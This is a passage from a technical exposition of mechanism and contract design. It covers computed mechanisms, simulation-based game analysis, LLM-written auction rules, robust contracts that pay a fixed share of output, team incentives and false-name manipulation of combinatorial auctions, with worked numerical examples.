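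VCG also makes the best choice for every pair of types. It scores lower only because it collects more money, and this arbitrator counts money paid as lost to the couple. If the payments went to their children and the arbitrator counted them as a benefit, both rules would reach 37.28. In a version with different utilities, Conitzer reports an expected total of 5,136 for VCG, compared with 5,248 for the best computed mechanism without payments or lotteries, 5,510 with lotteries and 5,688 with both. The computed mechanisms gain part of that advantage because they only have to make honesty each spouse's best choice when the other spouse is honest.

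The computed rule with payments in the table does not have this weakness, but it is strategy-proof only for the types on the list. If a low-type wife actually values the painting at 3, she gains by claiming to be attached, so she always gets the painting, even when her husband values it at 100. The expected total falls from 36.9 to 20.4, whereas VCG would still produce 31.8. The arbitrator could not tell her claim from a true one, so a computed rule can fail unnoticed too.

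The objective matters as much as the types. An arbitrator who keeps the payments, and must keep both spouses willing to take part, burns the painting when neither cares much for it and pays each 10 in compensation. Otherwise, an attached spouse gets it and pays 100, so expected revenue is 0.36 × 100 − 0.64 × 20 = 23.2. Selling the painting to a low-type husband for 2 would avoid the compensation, but an attached husband could then pretend not to care and pay 2 instead of 100, and revenue would fall to 21.6.

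A mechanism designed for one situation can also do what no mechanism can do in every situation. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out, in general, a mechanism that always makes the efficient choice, covers its costs exactly and leaves every participant willing to join, but Conitzer's slides give a case in which a computed mechanism does all three. Two agents are deciding whether to build a bridge that costs 6. The first values it at 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise at 1, and the second values it at 11 with probability 0.4 and otherwise at 2. They build unless both values are low, and pay as follows.

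| | Second agent low | Second agent high |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent low** | no bridge | first pays 0, second pays 6 |
| **First agent high** | first pays 4, second pays 2 | first pays 0.67, second pays 5.33 |

If the second agent's value is high, honesty brings it 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 5.67 = 5.4. Pretending to have a low value would get it the bridge for 2, but only when the first agent's value is high, so lying is worth exactly the same, 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. The computer has fitted the rules so closely to the designer's probability of 0.6 that lying becomes the better choice if the true probability is any higher. At 0.7, for example, lying would bring 6.3 and honesty about 5.5.

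### Simulating a few strategies

A supply chain or a financial market has no short list of outcomes, and often nobody can write down the payoffs. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey a method for such cases:

1. Build a simulator of the environment and its rules.
2. Choose a few strategies for each agent.
3. Run the simulator on combinations of these strategies and record the average payoffs.
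4. Find an equilibrium of the resulting table.
5. Search for a strategy that does better against this equilibrium, add it and repeat.

*Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains* (2013) applies the method to a routing protocol to test whether participants have reason to follow it. The analysis starts with the most obvious strategies and adds others based on the results.

In the survey's running example, three bidders take part in three auctions in a row. Each bids a fixed share (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of the value the next item would add to its winnings. After 10,000 simulations of each combination, the only equilibrium has everyone offering 0.3 and earning 51.5. Switching to 0.5 would earn a bidder 44.2, and switching to 0.7 would earn 28.9. Wellman and colleagues later try a share of 0.4, which earns 50.5. None of these runs shows what would happen if a bidder offered 0.2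 or changed its share after losing the first auction.

The *regret* of a set of strategies is the most a player could gain by deviating from it, and an equilibrium has a regret of zero. A simulation measures regret only against the strategies it includes. Adding strategies can raise the measured regret but never lower it, so apart from sampling noise, it is a lower bound on the true regret. One profitable deviation disproves a supposed equilibrium, but finding none among ten strategies does not rule out a profitable deviation to some other strategy.

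A small game in the survey shows how misleading a partial list of strategies can be. Strategies 1, 2 and 3 earn 1, 2 and 3 whatever the opponent does. Strategy 4 earns 4, 6, 8 or 4 against an opponent playing 1, 2, 3 or 4. An analyst who knows only strategy 1 predicts that both players will use it, but either could gain 3 by switching to strategy 4. This possible gain is the prediction's true regret. Adding strategy 2 to the list changes the prediction to strategy 2 and raises the regret to 4. Adding strategy 3 changes the prediction to strategy 3 and raises the regret to 5, even though neither player could gain by switching to another strategy on the list. The regret falls to zero only when the analyst adds strategy 4.

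An analyst who searched for the best reply to strategy 1 would have found strategy 4 at once. Step 5 is therefore the most important part of the method, but the search can find only strategies the simulator allows. Wellman and colleagues acknowledge that little theory connects equilibria of the restricted game with those of the full one, except in the limit, and that confidence usually rests on experiments.

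Even so, simulation can expose a bad rule. In the first supply-chain tournament of the Trading Agent Competition, a research contest between trading programs, the entrants bought far too many supplies. Vorobeychik and colleagues, whose 2006 study the survey describes, tested whether charging more for storage would solve this. They simulated the game at a range of storage costs and found the equilibrium strategies for each. Higher costs reduced purchases, but no reasonable cost reduced them enough. A designer who relied only on the fact that higher storage costs discourage buying would have adopted a rule that did not solve the problem.

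Language models can now do the search in step 5. Earlier systems trained a neural network to beat the current equilibrium, which took many simulated games and produced strategies that people could not read. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write each new strategy as a commented program. They tested these programs in 1,000-throw matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 hand-written programs, most from past competitions. The version with the best defence lost by an average of 25 points to its most dangerous opponent, while the neural-network baseline lost by 423.

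These figures measure the worst result against 43 programs, and a new opponent might do better, especially if it were written by someone who had read the code. By contrast, a player who picks each throw at random breaks even on average against every possible opponent, which can be proved in a few lines without simulations. Hennes and colleagues' programs are useful because they also exploit weak opponents, which random play cannot do.

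### Rules written by networks and language models

Neural networks can also serve as the mechanism. RegretNet, for example, takes in bids and outputs allocations and payments. Its training rewards revenue and penalises any gain that bidders could make by lying. This approach can handle auctions that are too complicated to solve analytically, but the resulting rule consists of numerical weights that are hard to interpret.

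*An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2025) uses language models to write auction rules as short programs. The model proposes a rule for who wins, the system scores it by its average revenue on simulated bids, and the model tries to improve on the best rules so far.

The system repairs each proposed rule before scoring it. A single-item auction can be strategy-proof only if a winner who raises her bid still wins. If a proposed rule violates this, the repair step raises the winner's price to the point above which she always wins, and cancels the sale if she bid less than that. Myerson's theory then determines the payments. Because the guarantee of honest bidding comes from a theorem, it covers every possible bid, however poor the model's proposal was. The simulated bids affect only the estimate of revenue.

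As a test, Liu and colleagues asked for an auction whose best design Myerson had already worked out. Let $F(v)$ be the probability that a bidder values the item at $v$ or less, and $f(v)$ the corresponding density. Myerson's rule gives the item to the bidder with the highest *virtual valuation*,

$$v - \frac{1 - F(v)}{f(v)}$$

and keeps it if every virtual valuation is negative. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula becomes $2v - 1$, so the seller refuses any bid below 0.5. With two bidders, this raises average revenue from 0.33 under the plain second-price rule to 0.42.

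GPT-3.5-Turbo began with a rule that returned zero and reached Myerson's formula after about 200 attempts. Stronger models such as GPT-4o produced it in one or two attempts, apparently from memory, since they cited Myerson when prompted to explain it. Liu and colleagues note that such recall would help little with an unsolved problem. GPT-3.5-Turbo's slower result is therefore better evidence that the search works.

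No comparable theorem is available to repair rules written in ordinary language for open-ended tasks. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, propose a loop for such cases. One language model writes the rules of cooperation, another looks for loopholes, a simulation measures the damage, and a third model suggests repairs. The system keeps every successful attack $\phi$ in an archive $\mathcal{A}$ and accepts a new set of rules only if

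$$L(M^{(k+1)}, \phi) \leq L(M^{(k)}, \phi) + \epsilon \quad \text{for every } \phi \in \mathcal{A}$$

where $L$ is the loss that the attack causes and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. This stops a repair from reopening an old loophole by much. But each revision may add another $\epsilon$, so ten revisions could add $10\epsilon$, and the test covers no attack outside the archive. Zhang and colleagues say that it does not prove the rules optimal, and they report no experiments on this part of their proposal.

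*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes a related search for written norms, using methods that researchers had mostly applied to mathematics and algorithms.

Other researchers use language models as the participants. Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, studied the game of Chicken, in which two players each choose to swerve or stay, and the worst result comes when both stay. The players had to reach an equilibrium in which exactly one swerves, and they failed even when they could talk first. They succeeded when another language model, acting as designer, could add statements to their instructions and change the number of messages, but only after the researchers had trained the designer for the task.

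Unlike the designer of an open system, that designer could read the players' private information and write directly into their instructions. The players were also told to seek an equilibrium. The experiment is closer to a single organisation coordinating its own agents than to a market of independent ones.

*Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports an experiment in which changing the rules altered the collective results of language-model agents while their preferences, payoff instructions and identities stayed the same. It recommends reporting the rules of a simulation, such as who moves first and who can leave, as carefully as the model and the prompt. With simulated agents, a designer can easily test two versions of a rule on the same agents before publishing either, although the result holds for those agents and may not carry over to agents that join later.

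### From written rules to a game

The Action Situation Language combines the two methods. It draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's framework for studying institutions. A community writes the rules of an interaction in a formal notation, and a program turns them into an *extensive-form game*, a tree that shows who can move at each point and where each move leads. Standard methods can then find the game's equilibria. To see what a new rule might do, the community adds it to the text and runs the program again.

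Suppose drone operators can reserve a corridor before they know whether they will need it, and using it is worth 10. If reservations are free, even an operator with a 30% chance of needing the corridor should reserve it, for an expected gain of 3. If a new rule charges 5 for an unused reservation, the same operator would expect 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5 and should wait, while an operator with an 80% chance of needing the corridor would still expect to gain 7. The analyst changes one rule and gets a new tree without building a second model by hand.

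The designer here still publishes only rules and lets the operators choose their own strategies. The designer uses the model to check the rules before they take effect. But the program builds the tree from the moves in the written description. If that description doesn't say that an operator can sell an unused reservation to a competitor, the tree will have no branch for it, and the fee will look more effective than it is.

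## Guarantees when the designer's model is incomplete

A regulator who cannot predict the effect of a fee on unused reservations may still be able to prove that delays stay under some limit, whether or not operators resell. Designers who take this third approach specify only what they are confident of and prove a bound that holds whatever the rest turns out to be. Depending on the designer, the unspecified part may be the agents' beliefs about one another, how agents choose among their moves, or which moves are available to them.

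### Unknown beliefs

The computed rule for the bridge could fail if one agent's estimate of the other's value differed from the designer's. The designer therefore had to know both the agents' values and their estimates of each other's values.

The economist Robert Wilson objected to assumptions of this kind in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of Trading Processes* (1987). Wilson argued that game theory is good at analysing the consequences of trading rules that everyone knows, but does badly when it also treats one agent's estimate of another's preferences as *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. "Only by repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions will the theory approximate reality," Wilson wrote. Economists now call the demand for rules that do not depend on such details the Wilson doctrine.

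Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris made the demand precise in *Robust Mechanism Design* (2005). They let each agent hold any beliefs at all about the others' types, about the others' beliefs, and so on upwards, and asked which rules make honest reporting an equilibrium in every case. If the designer has one particular outcome in mind for each combination of types, the answer is short. Each agent must still be content with its honest report after learning everyone's type, as long as the others were honest too:

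$$u_i(\theta, f(\theta)) \;\geq\; u_i(\theta, f(\hat\theta_i,\theta_{-i}))$$

Here $f$ gives the outcome, including any payments. The inequality contains no probabilities and must hold for all types and all false reports $\hat\theta_i$. When an agent's payoff depends only on its own type, the condition is the same as strategy-proofness, so the second-price rule satisfies it and the computed bridge rule does not.

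A rule designed without the probabilities can fail to cover the cost of the bridge. Suppose the second agent's value for the bridge is high, so the bridge goes ahead whatever the first agent reports. A rule that never rewards a lie must then charge the first agent the same for either report. It can charge at most 1, because a first agent with a low value would refuse to pay more. By the same reasoning, the second agent pays at most 2 whenever the first has a high value. When both values are high, the rule therefore collects at most 3 towards a bridge that costs 6.

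In *Foundations of Dominant-Strategy Mechanisms* (2007), Chung and Ely considered a seller who knows how bidders' values are distributed but not what the bidders believe. Under a regularity condition on that distribution, no auction guarantees such a seller more average revenue than the best strategy-proof one.

### Unknown behaviour

In many systems no agent has a dominant strategy, and a designer cannot be sure that agents built by strangers will find an equilibrium. Tim Roughgarden's *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (2009) shows that the designer can sometimes still limit how inefficient the outcome is. The *price of anarchy* is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost.

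In one example, three drone operators share six corridors, $g_1, g_2, g_3$ and $h_1, h_2, h_3$. Flying through a corridor takes as many minutes as there are operators using it. Operator 1 can take a short route through $g_1$ and $h_1$, or a long one through $g_2$, $h_2$ and $h_3$. The other two have the same choice with the corridor numbers rotated. If all three fly the short route, each needs 2 minutes and the total is 6. If all three fly the long route, each shares two corridors with one other operator and has the third to itself, so each needs 5 minutes and the total is 15. An operator that switched alone to its short route would share one corridor with two others and the second with one other, which also takes 3 + 2 = 5 minutes. No operator gains by switching, so all three flying the long route is an equilibrium, with a total flight time 5/2 times the minimum.

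No equilibrium can be worse than this in any *congestion game* with linear costs, meaning any game in which agents choose among sets of shared resources and the cost of each resource rises in a straight line with its number of users. Two groups of researchers proved the bound for equilibria in 2005. Roughgarden's contribution was to show how little of the proof depends on equilibrium. Let $s$ be what the agents actually do, $s^*$ the best arrangement, $C_i$ the cost to agent $i$ and $C$ the total. Then

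$$C(s) \;\leq\; \sum_i C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \;\leq\; \tfrac{5}{3}\,C(s^*) + \tfrac{1}{3}\,C(s)$$

and moving the last term to the left gives $C(s) \leq \tfrac{5}{2}\,C(s^*)$. Only the first inequality uses the agents' behaviour: in equilibrium, no agent gains by switching to its part of the best arrangement. The second is arithmetic about linear costs and holds for anything the agents might do.

The first inequality also holds on average for agents that *learn without regret*. Over many rounds, the average cost of such an agent ends up no higher than if it had used its best single route throughout. Several simple learning algorithms have this property, and an agent can run one without knowing the others' goals. The designer does not need to know which no-regret algorithm each operator uses, or whether their play converges, to guarantee that the long-run average total cost is at most 5/2 times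 the lowest possible.

The bound even holds for some moves the designer did not foresee. If operators discover a new route through corridors where delay grows linearly with traffic, the lowest possible total delay cannot rise, so 5/2 times the old minimum is still a valid limit. But the bound does not cover an operator that flies slower routes to harm a rival, because it assumes that no operator could reduce its own delay by switching routes. It is also a weak guarantee, since a system that takes 15 minutes when 6 is possible satisfies it. If delay grows with the square of traffic, the factor rises to about 9.6.

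### Unknown actions

*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) studies a designer who does not know everything the agent can do. A client (the *principal* in economics) hires an agent and sees the output but not how the agent produced it. The client knows some of the agent's possible actions, but there may be others, and the client does not know what they are or how likely they are.

Carroll, in *Robust Incentives for Effort*, illustrates the idea with one known action, which yields output worth 90 on average and costs the agent 10. Suppose the client pays the agent a share $a$ of whatever it produces. The known action would earn the agent $90a - 10$. If the agent does something else, with average output $E[y]$ and cost $c$, it must expect to earn at least as much:

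$$a\,E[y] \;\geq\; a\,E[y] - c \;\geq\; 90a - 10$$

Average output is therefore at least $90 - 10/a$. The client keeps the fraction $1 - a$ of it and so can count on

$$(1-a)\left(90 - \frac{10}{a}\right) = 100 - 90a - \frac{10}{a}$$

The derivative, $-90 + 10/a^2$, is zero at $a = 1/3$, where the guarantee is 40.

| Agent's share | Client's profit if the known action is the only one | Least average output | Client's guaranteed profit |
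|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/5 | 72 | 40 | 32 |
| 1/3 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 1/2 | 45 | 70 | 35 |

A client who trusted the list would pay the agent 1/9 of the output's value. The agent would then earn nothing from the known action after its cost, and the client would get 80 if the agent broke the tie in the client's favour. But if the agent could also produce output worth 1 for free, it would do that instead, earning 1/9 and leaving the client 8/9. Free actions that produce even less would bring the client's profit arbitrarily close to zero.

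With a share of 1/3, the agent earns 20 from the known action. The agent would switch to a free alternative only if it produced at least 60, which would leave the client at least 40. If the list was complete, this protection has cost the client 20.

For a known action with average output $E$ and cost $c$, the best share is $\sqrt{c/E}$ and the guarantee is $(\sqrt{E} - \sqrt{c})^2$. A client who knows of several actions applies these formulas to the one with the largest $\sqrt{E} - \sqrt{c}$.

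### Why a fixed share does best

Carroll proved that no contract, even one with bonuses, thresholds and caps, guarantees the client more than the best fixed share does.

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong with a bonus. Output can be worth 0, 1 or 7. The agent can do nothing, which costs 0 and produces 0. It can also produce 1 or 7 with equal probability at a cost of 1, or produce 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise at a cost of 2. If these are the only actions, the best contract pays 3 for an output of 7 and nothing otherwise, which leaves the client 3.5 on average.

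Under this contract, either costly action earns the agent 0.5. Suppose the agent also has a free trick that produces 7 slightly more than one time in six, and otherwise 0. The trick earns the agent a little over 0.5, so the agent uses it. The client then makes 4 about one time in six, which averages about 0.67.

Carroll's proof shows how to improve any such contract. Draw it as a curve, with output on the horizontal axis and pay on the vertical one. Every action the agent could take corresponds to a point, its average output and average pay, somewhere in the region that the curve spans. The client knows only that the agent will expect to earn at least some amount $V_0$, which the known actions already offer. Among the points that pay at least $V_0$, the worst for the client lies on the edge of the region, and a straight line can touch the region there without cutting through it. For some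 numbers $\kappa$ and $\lambda > 0$, the old contract $w$ therefore satisfies

$$y - w(y) \;\geq\; \kappa + \lambda\, w(y) \quad \text{for every output } y$$

and its guarantee is exactly $\kappa + \lambda V_0$. Now let the client use the line itself as the contract:

$$w'(y) = \frac{y - \kappa}{1 + \lambda}$$

The line pays at least as much as the old contract at every output, so the agent can still expect at least $V_0$. The inequality above now holds with equality, so the client is still guaranteed at least $\kappa + \lambda V_0$. If the line includes a fixed payment on top of the share, the client can drop it to save money without changing which action the agent prefers.

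In the example, the line runs from pay of 0 at an output of 0 to pay of 3 at an output of 7, so pay is 3/7 of output. Replacing the bonus with this share raises the guarantee from 0.67 to 0.95, and choosing the best share raises it further.

| Contract | Client's profit if the list is complete | Client's guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 for an output of 7, otherwise nothing | 3.50 | 0.67 |
| 3/7 of output | 2.29 | 0.95 |
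| 1/2 of output | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 58% of output | 2.54 | 1.07 |

A client might sensibly prefer the half share to the theoretical best, because it lowers the guarantee by 0.07 but earns almost half a unit more if the list is complete.

### What the client must still know

The theorem assumes that the client can measure output correctly, that both sides care only about how much money they make on average, and that the agent picks the action that pays it the most. It also assumes that at least one known action produces more than it costs. The result depends more on the theorem's other assumptions.

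Payments to the agent cannot be negative. Without this limit, the client in the first example could sell the job to the agent, charging it 80 in advance and letting it keep all the output. The known action would make this deal barely worthwhile for the agent, and the client would have 80 whatever the agent did next.

The model also assumes that the agent's costs are never negative, which rules out actions that the agent would enjoy or profit from for reasons of its own. Carroll shows that one can relax this assumption a little. If an unknown action might bring the agent a private benefit of up to 30, the best share rises from 1/3 to 2/3 and the guarantee falls from 40 to 10. If the benefit could reach 80, no contract would guarantee anything. Carroll therefore considers the model unsuitable where an agent might steal the output, which is a real danger in a system that admits strangers.

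The theorem also requires a wide set of possible unknown actions. It still holds if the agent has at most one action that the client missed, or if the client knows a minimum cost for each level of average output. But a client who believes that any missing action closely resembles a known one cannot rely on the theorem.

Other researchers reached the same kind of contract by assuming different gaps in the client's knowledge. In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018), the client knows the cost and average output of every action but not how the output varies, and a fixed share again gives the best guarantee. In *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (Liu, 2022), the client hires one agent after another, sees which action each one takes and revises the contract, and fixed shares remain best.

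Dütting and colleagues also give a less pessimistic reason to use contracts that pay the agent a fixed share. A client who hires repeatedly can look for a good share by trial and error, and paying slightly more than the best share costs only slightly more. The total loss over $S$ rounds then grows roughly as $S^{2/3}$. For contracts with a separate payment for each of many possible outcomes, the loss grows almost in proportion to $S$, because a small error in one payment can make the agent switch to a much worse action. Dütting and colleagues suggest performance pay for AI agents, whose providers now usually charge by the token or by subscription. However, they list the agents' vast and changing sets of actions among the problems contract theory has barely begun to address.

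### Drawing the share at random

Carroll compared contracts that the client picks outright and suspected that a client could do better by drawing one at random. Kambhampati (2022) proved in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* that the client can do better this way whenever the best fixed share is above zero.

Suppose the client in the first example tosses a coin to choose between shares of 1/3 and 0.3. If the share were always 0.3, the worst case would be a free action that produced just under 57. But if the coin toss set the share at 1/3, an agent with only that alternative would reject it and produce 90 by the known action. For the agent to choose a free action under both shares, it must produce at least 60. At 60, the client keeps 40 or 42, an average of 41, compared with 40 under a fixed share of 1/3.

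Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, worked out the best random contract. The agent still only ever receives an offer of a fixed share, so the case for sharing output survives. For the example, their formula gives a guarantee of

$$\max_a \frac{90a - 10}{-\ln(1-a)} \approx 51$$

with the client drawing shares between 0 and about 0.43. When the known action costs nearly as much as it produces, the random contract can guarantee many times what the best fixed share does.

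But if the list is complete and the agent can decline to work, the client again averages 51 with the random share, compared with 60 from a fixed share of 1/3. About a fifth of the draws fall below 1/9, which is too low for the agent to gain from the known action. The draw also helps only if it comes after the agent's abilities are settled, as Kambhampati notes. If a software agent can acquire a new tool after seeing its share, the client can again count on no more than 40.

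### When the agent can search

In Carroll's model, the agent makes a single choice. *Robust Contracting for Sequential Search* (Durandard, Vaidya and Xu, 2025) instead lets the agent try several projects in turn and hand in the best result, and this one change leads to a different contract.

Suppose the known project costs 10 to explore and yields 180 half the time and nothing otherwise, so its average yield is again 90. The best contract now resembles a debt. The client keeps the first 160 of whatever the agent hands in, and the agent keeps the rest. The known project earns the agent 20 half the time, which just covers its cost, and brings the client 80 on average. If the agent finds a safe project worth less than 160, it earns nothing by handing it in, so it has no reason to stop there. If the safe project is worth more, the client gets 160. The client is therefore guaranteed at least 80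 on average, which is the known project's full value after its cost.

| Contract | Guarantee if the agent chooses once | Guarantee if the agent can search |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gets 1/3 | 40 | 60 |
| Agent gets 2/9 | 35 | 70 |
| Client keeps the first 160 | 0 | 80 |

The best fixed share for a searching agent is 2/9. It does worse than the debt because, under a fixed share, an agent that already has a safe, mediocre result stops searching too early. The debt fails completely when the agent chooses only once, because even the smallest free chance of a large output would draw the agent away from the known project.

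In both columns, the client knows the same project and plans for the worst case. The contracts differ because the client makes different assumptions about the unknown actions. A designer who uses worst-case methods doesn't have to list every action but still has to model what kinds of action might be missing, and a mistake in that model can reduce a guarantee of 40 to zero.

### Is the worst case worth planning for?

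The share of 1/3 is right for a client who cannot put any probability on the missing actions. Many clients have some idea. Suppose a client thinks that the worst case will occur with probability $p$ and otherwise trusts the list. The average profit from a share $a$ is then

$$(1-a)\left(90 - \frac{10p}{a}\right)$$

which is highest at $a = \sqrt{p}/3$, as long as this is at least 1/9. For $p = 1/4$, the best share is 1/6 and the client averages 62.5. Paying 1/9 would bring 60 and paying 1/3 only 55. Even a client who sees a one-in-four chance of the most harmful surprise possible would lose more by following the worst-case rule than by ignoring surprises altogether.

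When the list of actions is complete, insisting on a fixed share can cost the client much more than this. Dütting and colleagues report that with $n$ possible actions, the best contract can earn the client up to $n$ times as much as the best fixed share. A gap that large requires many actions whose costs and outputs both vary enormously.

Carroll suggests that people who write contracts cannot write down their problem in full, so they settle for a contract that does tolerably well across many rough versions of it. He does not claim that they actually maximise a worst case. On this reading, the guarantee supports fixed shares in general more strongly than it supports paying exactly one third.

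### Teams and subcontractors

Unknown actions cause more harm when agents can use them against one another. In *Robust Incentives for Teams*, Dai and Toikka (2022) study a designer who knows only some of the actions that team members can take.

*Robust Incentives for Teams* (Dai and Toikka, 2017 working version) illustrates the danger with a tournament. Two agents compete for a bonus that goes to whichever produces more, and they split it if they tie. Each also has a free action that the designer missed, such as sabotaging the other or taking credit for its work. An agent that does this alone wins the whole bonus. If both do it, they produce nothing and split the bonus. This is the only equilibrium, so the designer pays the full bonus for no output.

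Dai and Toikka prove that a contract is exposed to races of this kind unless the agents' payments all rise and fall together, and that an exposed contract guarantees the designer no more profit than paying nothing would. Giving each agent a fixed share of the team's total output provides the best guarantee. Even a designer who can measure each agent's work separately should therefore pay for the joint result, contrary to the usual advice to use every informative measure.

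Agents who share pay have an incentive to free ride. Suppose two agents who split their output equally can together produce 35 at a cost of 10 each, while one working alone produces nothing. If both work, each earns 17.5 − 10 = 7.5. Now suppose each can also coast at no cost, and output is 16 if only one does. Coasting then earns 8, so one agent switches. The other would lose 2 by continuing to work, so it stops too, and output falls to zero. If agents can idle for free, dividing the output among them guarantees a surplus only if the output exceeds $(\sqrt{c_1} + \sqrt{c_2})^2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are their costs. In this example the threshold is 40, twice the total cost of the work.

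Kambhampati (2024), in *Robust performance evaluation of independent agents*, finds that a designer who does not know every action the agents can take should generally link their pay, even when they work independently.

An agent may also pass the work on to somebody else. Walton and Carroll (2022), in *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, consider a client who pays a supervisor, who in turn pays a worker. A fixed share remains the client's best contract if the supervisor knows everything the worker can do, or if the supervisor may know more than the client but still guards against surprises. If the supervisor knows exactly as little as the client and also plans for the worst, a fixed share may not be best. The result requires the supervisor's choices to respond consistently to pay. An option the supervisor has passed over must not become attractive when a new contract pays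 less for it and more for everything the supervisor might have chosen. A client whose agent hires other agents would have to know something about how that agent makes its contracts.

### Actions that nobody can describe in advance

Unlike Carroll's client, who can define output, the parties to some deals cannot describe beforehand what they will want done. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that this need not limit their contract, provided they can foresee the possible payoffs and how likely each is.

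Suppose a buyer will need a part next year that neither the buyer nor the seller can specify today. Both know the right part will be worth either 60 or 100 to the buyer. They can make today's contract depend on that value and leave the description blank. Next year, when both can see what the part is and what it is worth, they fill in the description and the buyer reports the value.

The contract needs a way to catch false reports, and economists had already devised one. If the buyer reports a value of 60 when the true value is 100, the seller can challenge the report. The buyer then pays a fine and is offered the part for 80. Only a buyer who values it at 100 would accept, so accepting proves that the report was false, and the seller collects the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller pays a fine for a false challenge. Expecting this, the buyer tells the truth, and no one pays a fine. Maskin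 and Tirole showed that such devices let the parties achieve whatever they could have achieved by describing every possibility at the start.

Ilya Segal, and Oliver Hart and John Moore, replied the same year, asking what happens if the parties cannot promise not to renegotiate. A threat works only if the parties would carry it out, and two parties facing an outcome that is bad for both will agree on something else. In their models, as the number of possible versions of the part grows, the best contract ends up achieving hardly more than no contract. Maskin and Tirole had also considered renegotiation, but their result then needs further conditions, including some risk aversion.

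The scheme also requires both sides to know the value of the part and to know that the other knows it, which is the sort of assumption Wilson wanted theorists to give up. In *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (2012), Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues gave each side a slightly unreliable signal of the value instead of certain knowledge. However small the chance of error, the challenge scheme no longer produced truthful reports, even approximately.

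## Moves the designer did not foresee

The proof that honest bidding is best in the telephone market assumes that each carrier submits one bid. It does not cover the case where MCI registers a second company and bids twice, but the result would still hold. The winner receives the amount of the second-lowest bid, and an extra bid from MCI can only lower that amount or leave it unchanged, so MCI would gain nothing from the second company.

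When agents bid on combinations of items, the VCG mechanism makes truthful bidding the best strategy only if every agent bids under a single name.

### One bidder under two names

*Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) describes a sale of two items, A and B, such as a take-off slot and a landing slot. One bidder offers 100 for the pair. Another values the pair at 80, and neither has any use for a single item. VCG accepts the combination of bids with the highest total and charges each winner the lowest bid that would still have won. If both bidders are honest, the first gets the pair and pays 80.

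Now the second bidder opens two accounts and bids 80 on A from one and 80 on B from the other. The auctioneer sees three bidders. The two single-item bids total 160 and beat the rival's bid of 100. The account that won A pays 20, because a bid of 20 would still have won: 20 + 80 matches the rival's 100. The other account pays 20 for B for the same reason. The second bidder therefore pays 40 for a pair it values at 80. The seller gets 40 instead of 80, and the items go to the bidder who values them less.

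The price of each item is 100 minus the bid that the other name makes, so the bidder pays less by bidding more.

| Bid under each name | Price of each item | Bidder's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | loses both | 0 |
| 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 80 | 20 | 40 |
| 100 | 0 | 80 |

Strategy-proofness still holds for each name taken separately, since the name that bids on A cannot lower its own price by changing its own bid. But the agent cares about all its names together. If name $j$ wins the bundle $B_j$ and pays $\pi_j$, the agent's payoff is

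$$v_i\Big(\bigcup_j B_j\Big) - \sum_j \pi_j$$

The strategy-proofness condition holds all other reports fixed, including any that the same agent submits under another name. The theorem remains true, but it does not rule out that an agent could gain by coordinating its reports across several names.

A bidder who would have won anyway can also use false names to pay less. *False-name-Proof Combinatorial Auction Mechanisms* (Yokoo, 2010) gives an example in which a bidder values one item at 6, another at 5 and the pair at 11, while a rival offers 8 for the pair. The first bidder would pay 8 under one name but only 3 + 2 = 5 under two.

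Conitzer and Yokoo add a variant in which the bidder abandons one of its names. One bidder offers 100 for A and B together, and another offers 40 for A. A third wants only B and values it at 20, so it would lose if it bid honestly. Instead it bids 100 on A under one name and 60 on B under another. Both names win, with prices of 40 for A and 0 for B. The bidder then abandons the first name without paying for A, and keeps B for free.

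Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, extended the theory by treating the set of names an agent can use as part of its private information. A mechanism is *false-name-proof* if each agent has a dominant strategy of reporting its true type under one name and leaving the others unused. They also found a condition under which VCG passes this test. Let $U(S)$ be the highest total value that a set $S$ of bidders could get from the items. VCG is false-name-proof if, whenever $Y$ is part of a larger set $Z$,

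$$U(Z \cup W) - U(Z) \;\leq\; U(Y \cup W) - U(Y)$$

The condition requires newcomers $W$ to add less value when more bidders are already there. The slots violate it, because the name that bids on B adds nothing when the only other bidder is the one offering 100, but adds 60 once the name that bids on A has joined.

The condition holds, for example, when a seller offers identical units and each extra unit is worth no more to a bidder than the last. But sellers often choose a combinatorial auction, which accepts bids on combinations of items, because some items are worth more together. VCG is therefore vulnerable in many of the sales where it is most useful.

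### The price of repair

Yokoo and colleagues proved that no combinatorial auction can be false-name-proof and also always give the items to the bidders who value them most. Their proof applies to the figures above. Suppose some auction did both.

1. Three separate bidders offer 80 for A, 80 for B and 100 for the pair. The two single-item bidders must win. The one who wants A would also have to win if A were worth only 21 to it, and it would then refuse to pay more than 21. It cannot pay more when its value is 80 either, or it would claim a value of 21. Each winner therefore pays at most 21.
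2. A single bidder values each item at 80 and the pair at 160, against the same rival. It must win both. By splitting into two names, it could recreate the first case and pay at most 42, so the auction cannot charge it more than 42 under one name.
3. A single bidder values each item at 40 and the pair at 80, so the rival should win. But this bidder can claim the values from the second case, take the pair for at most 42 and gain at least 38.

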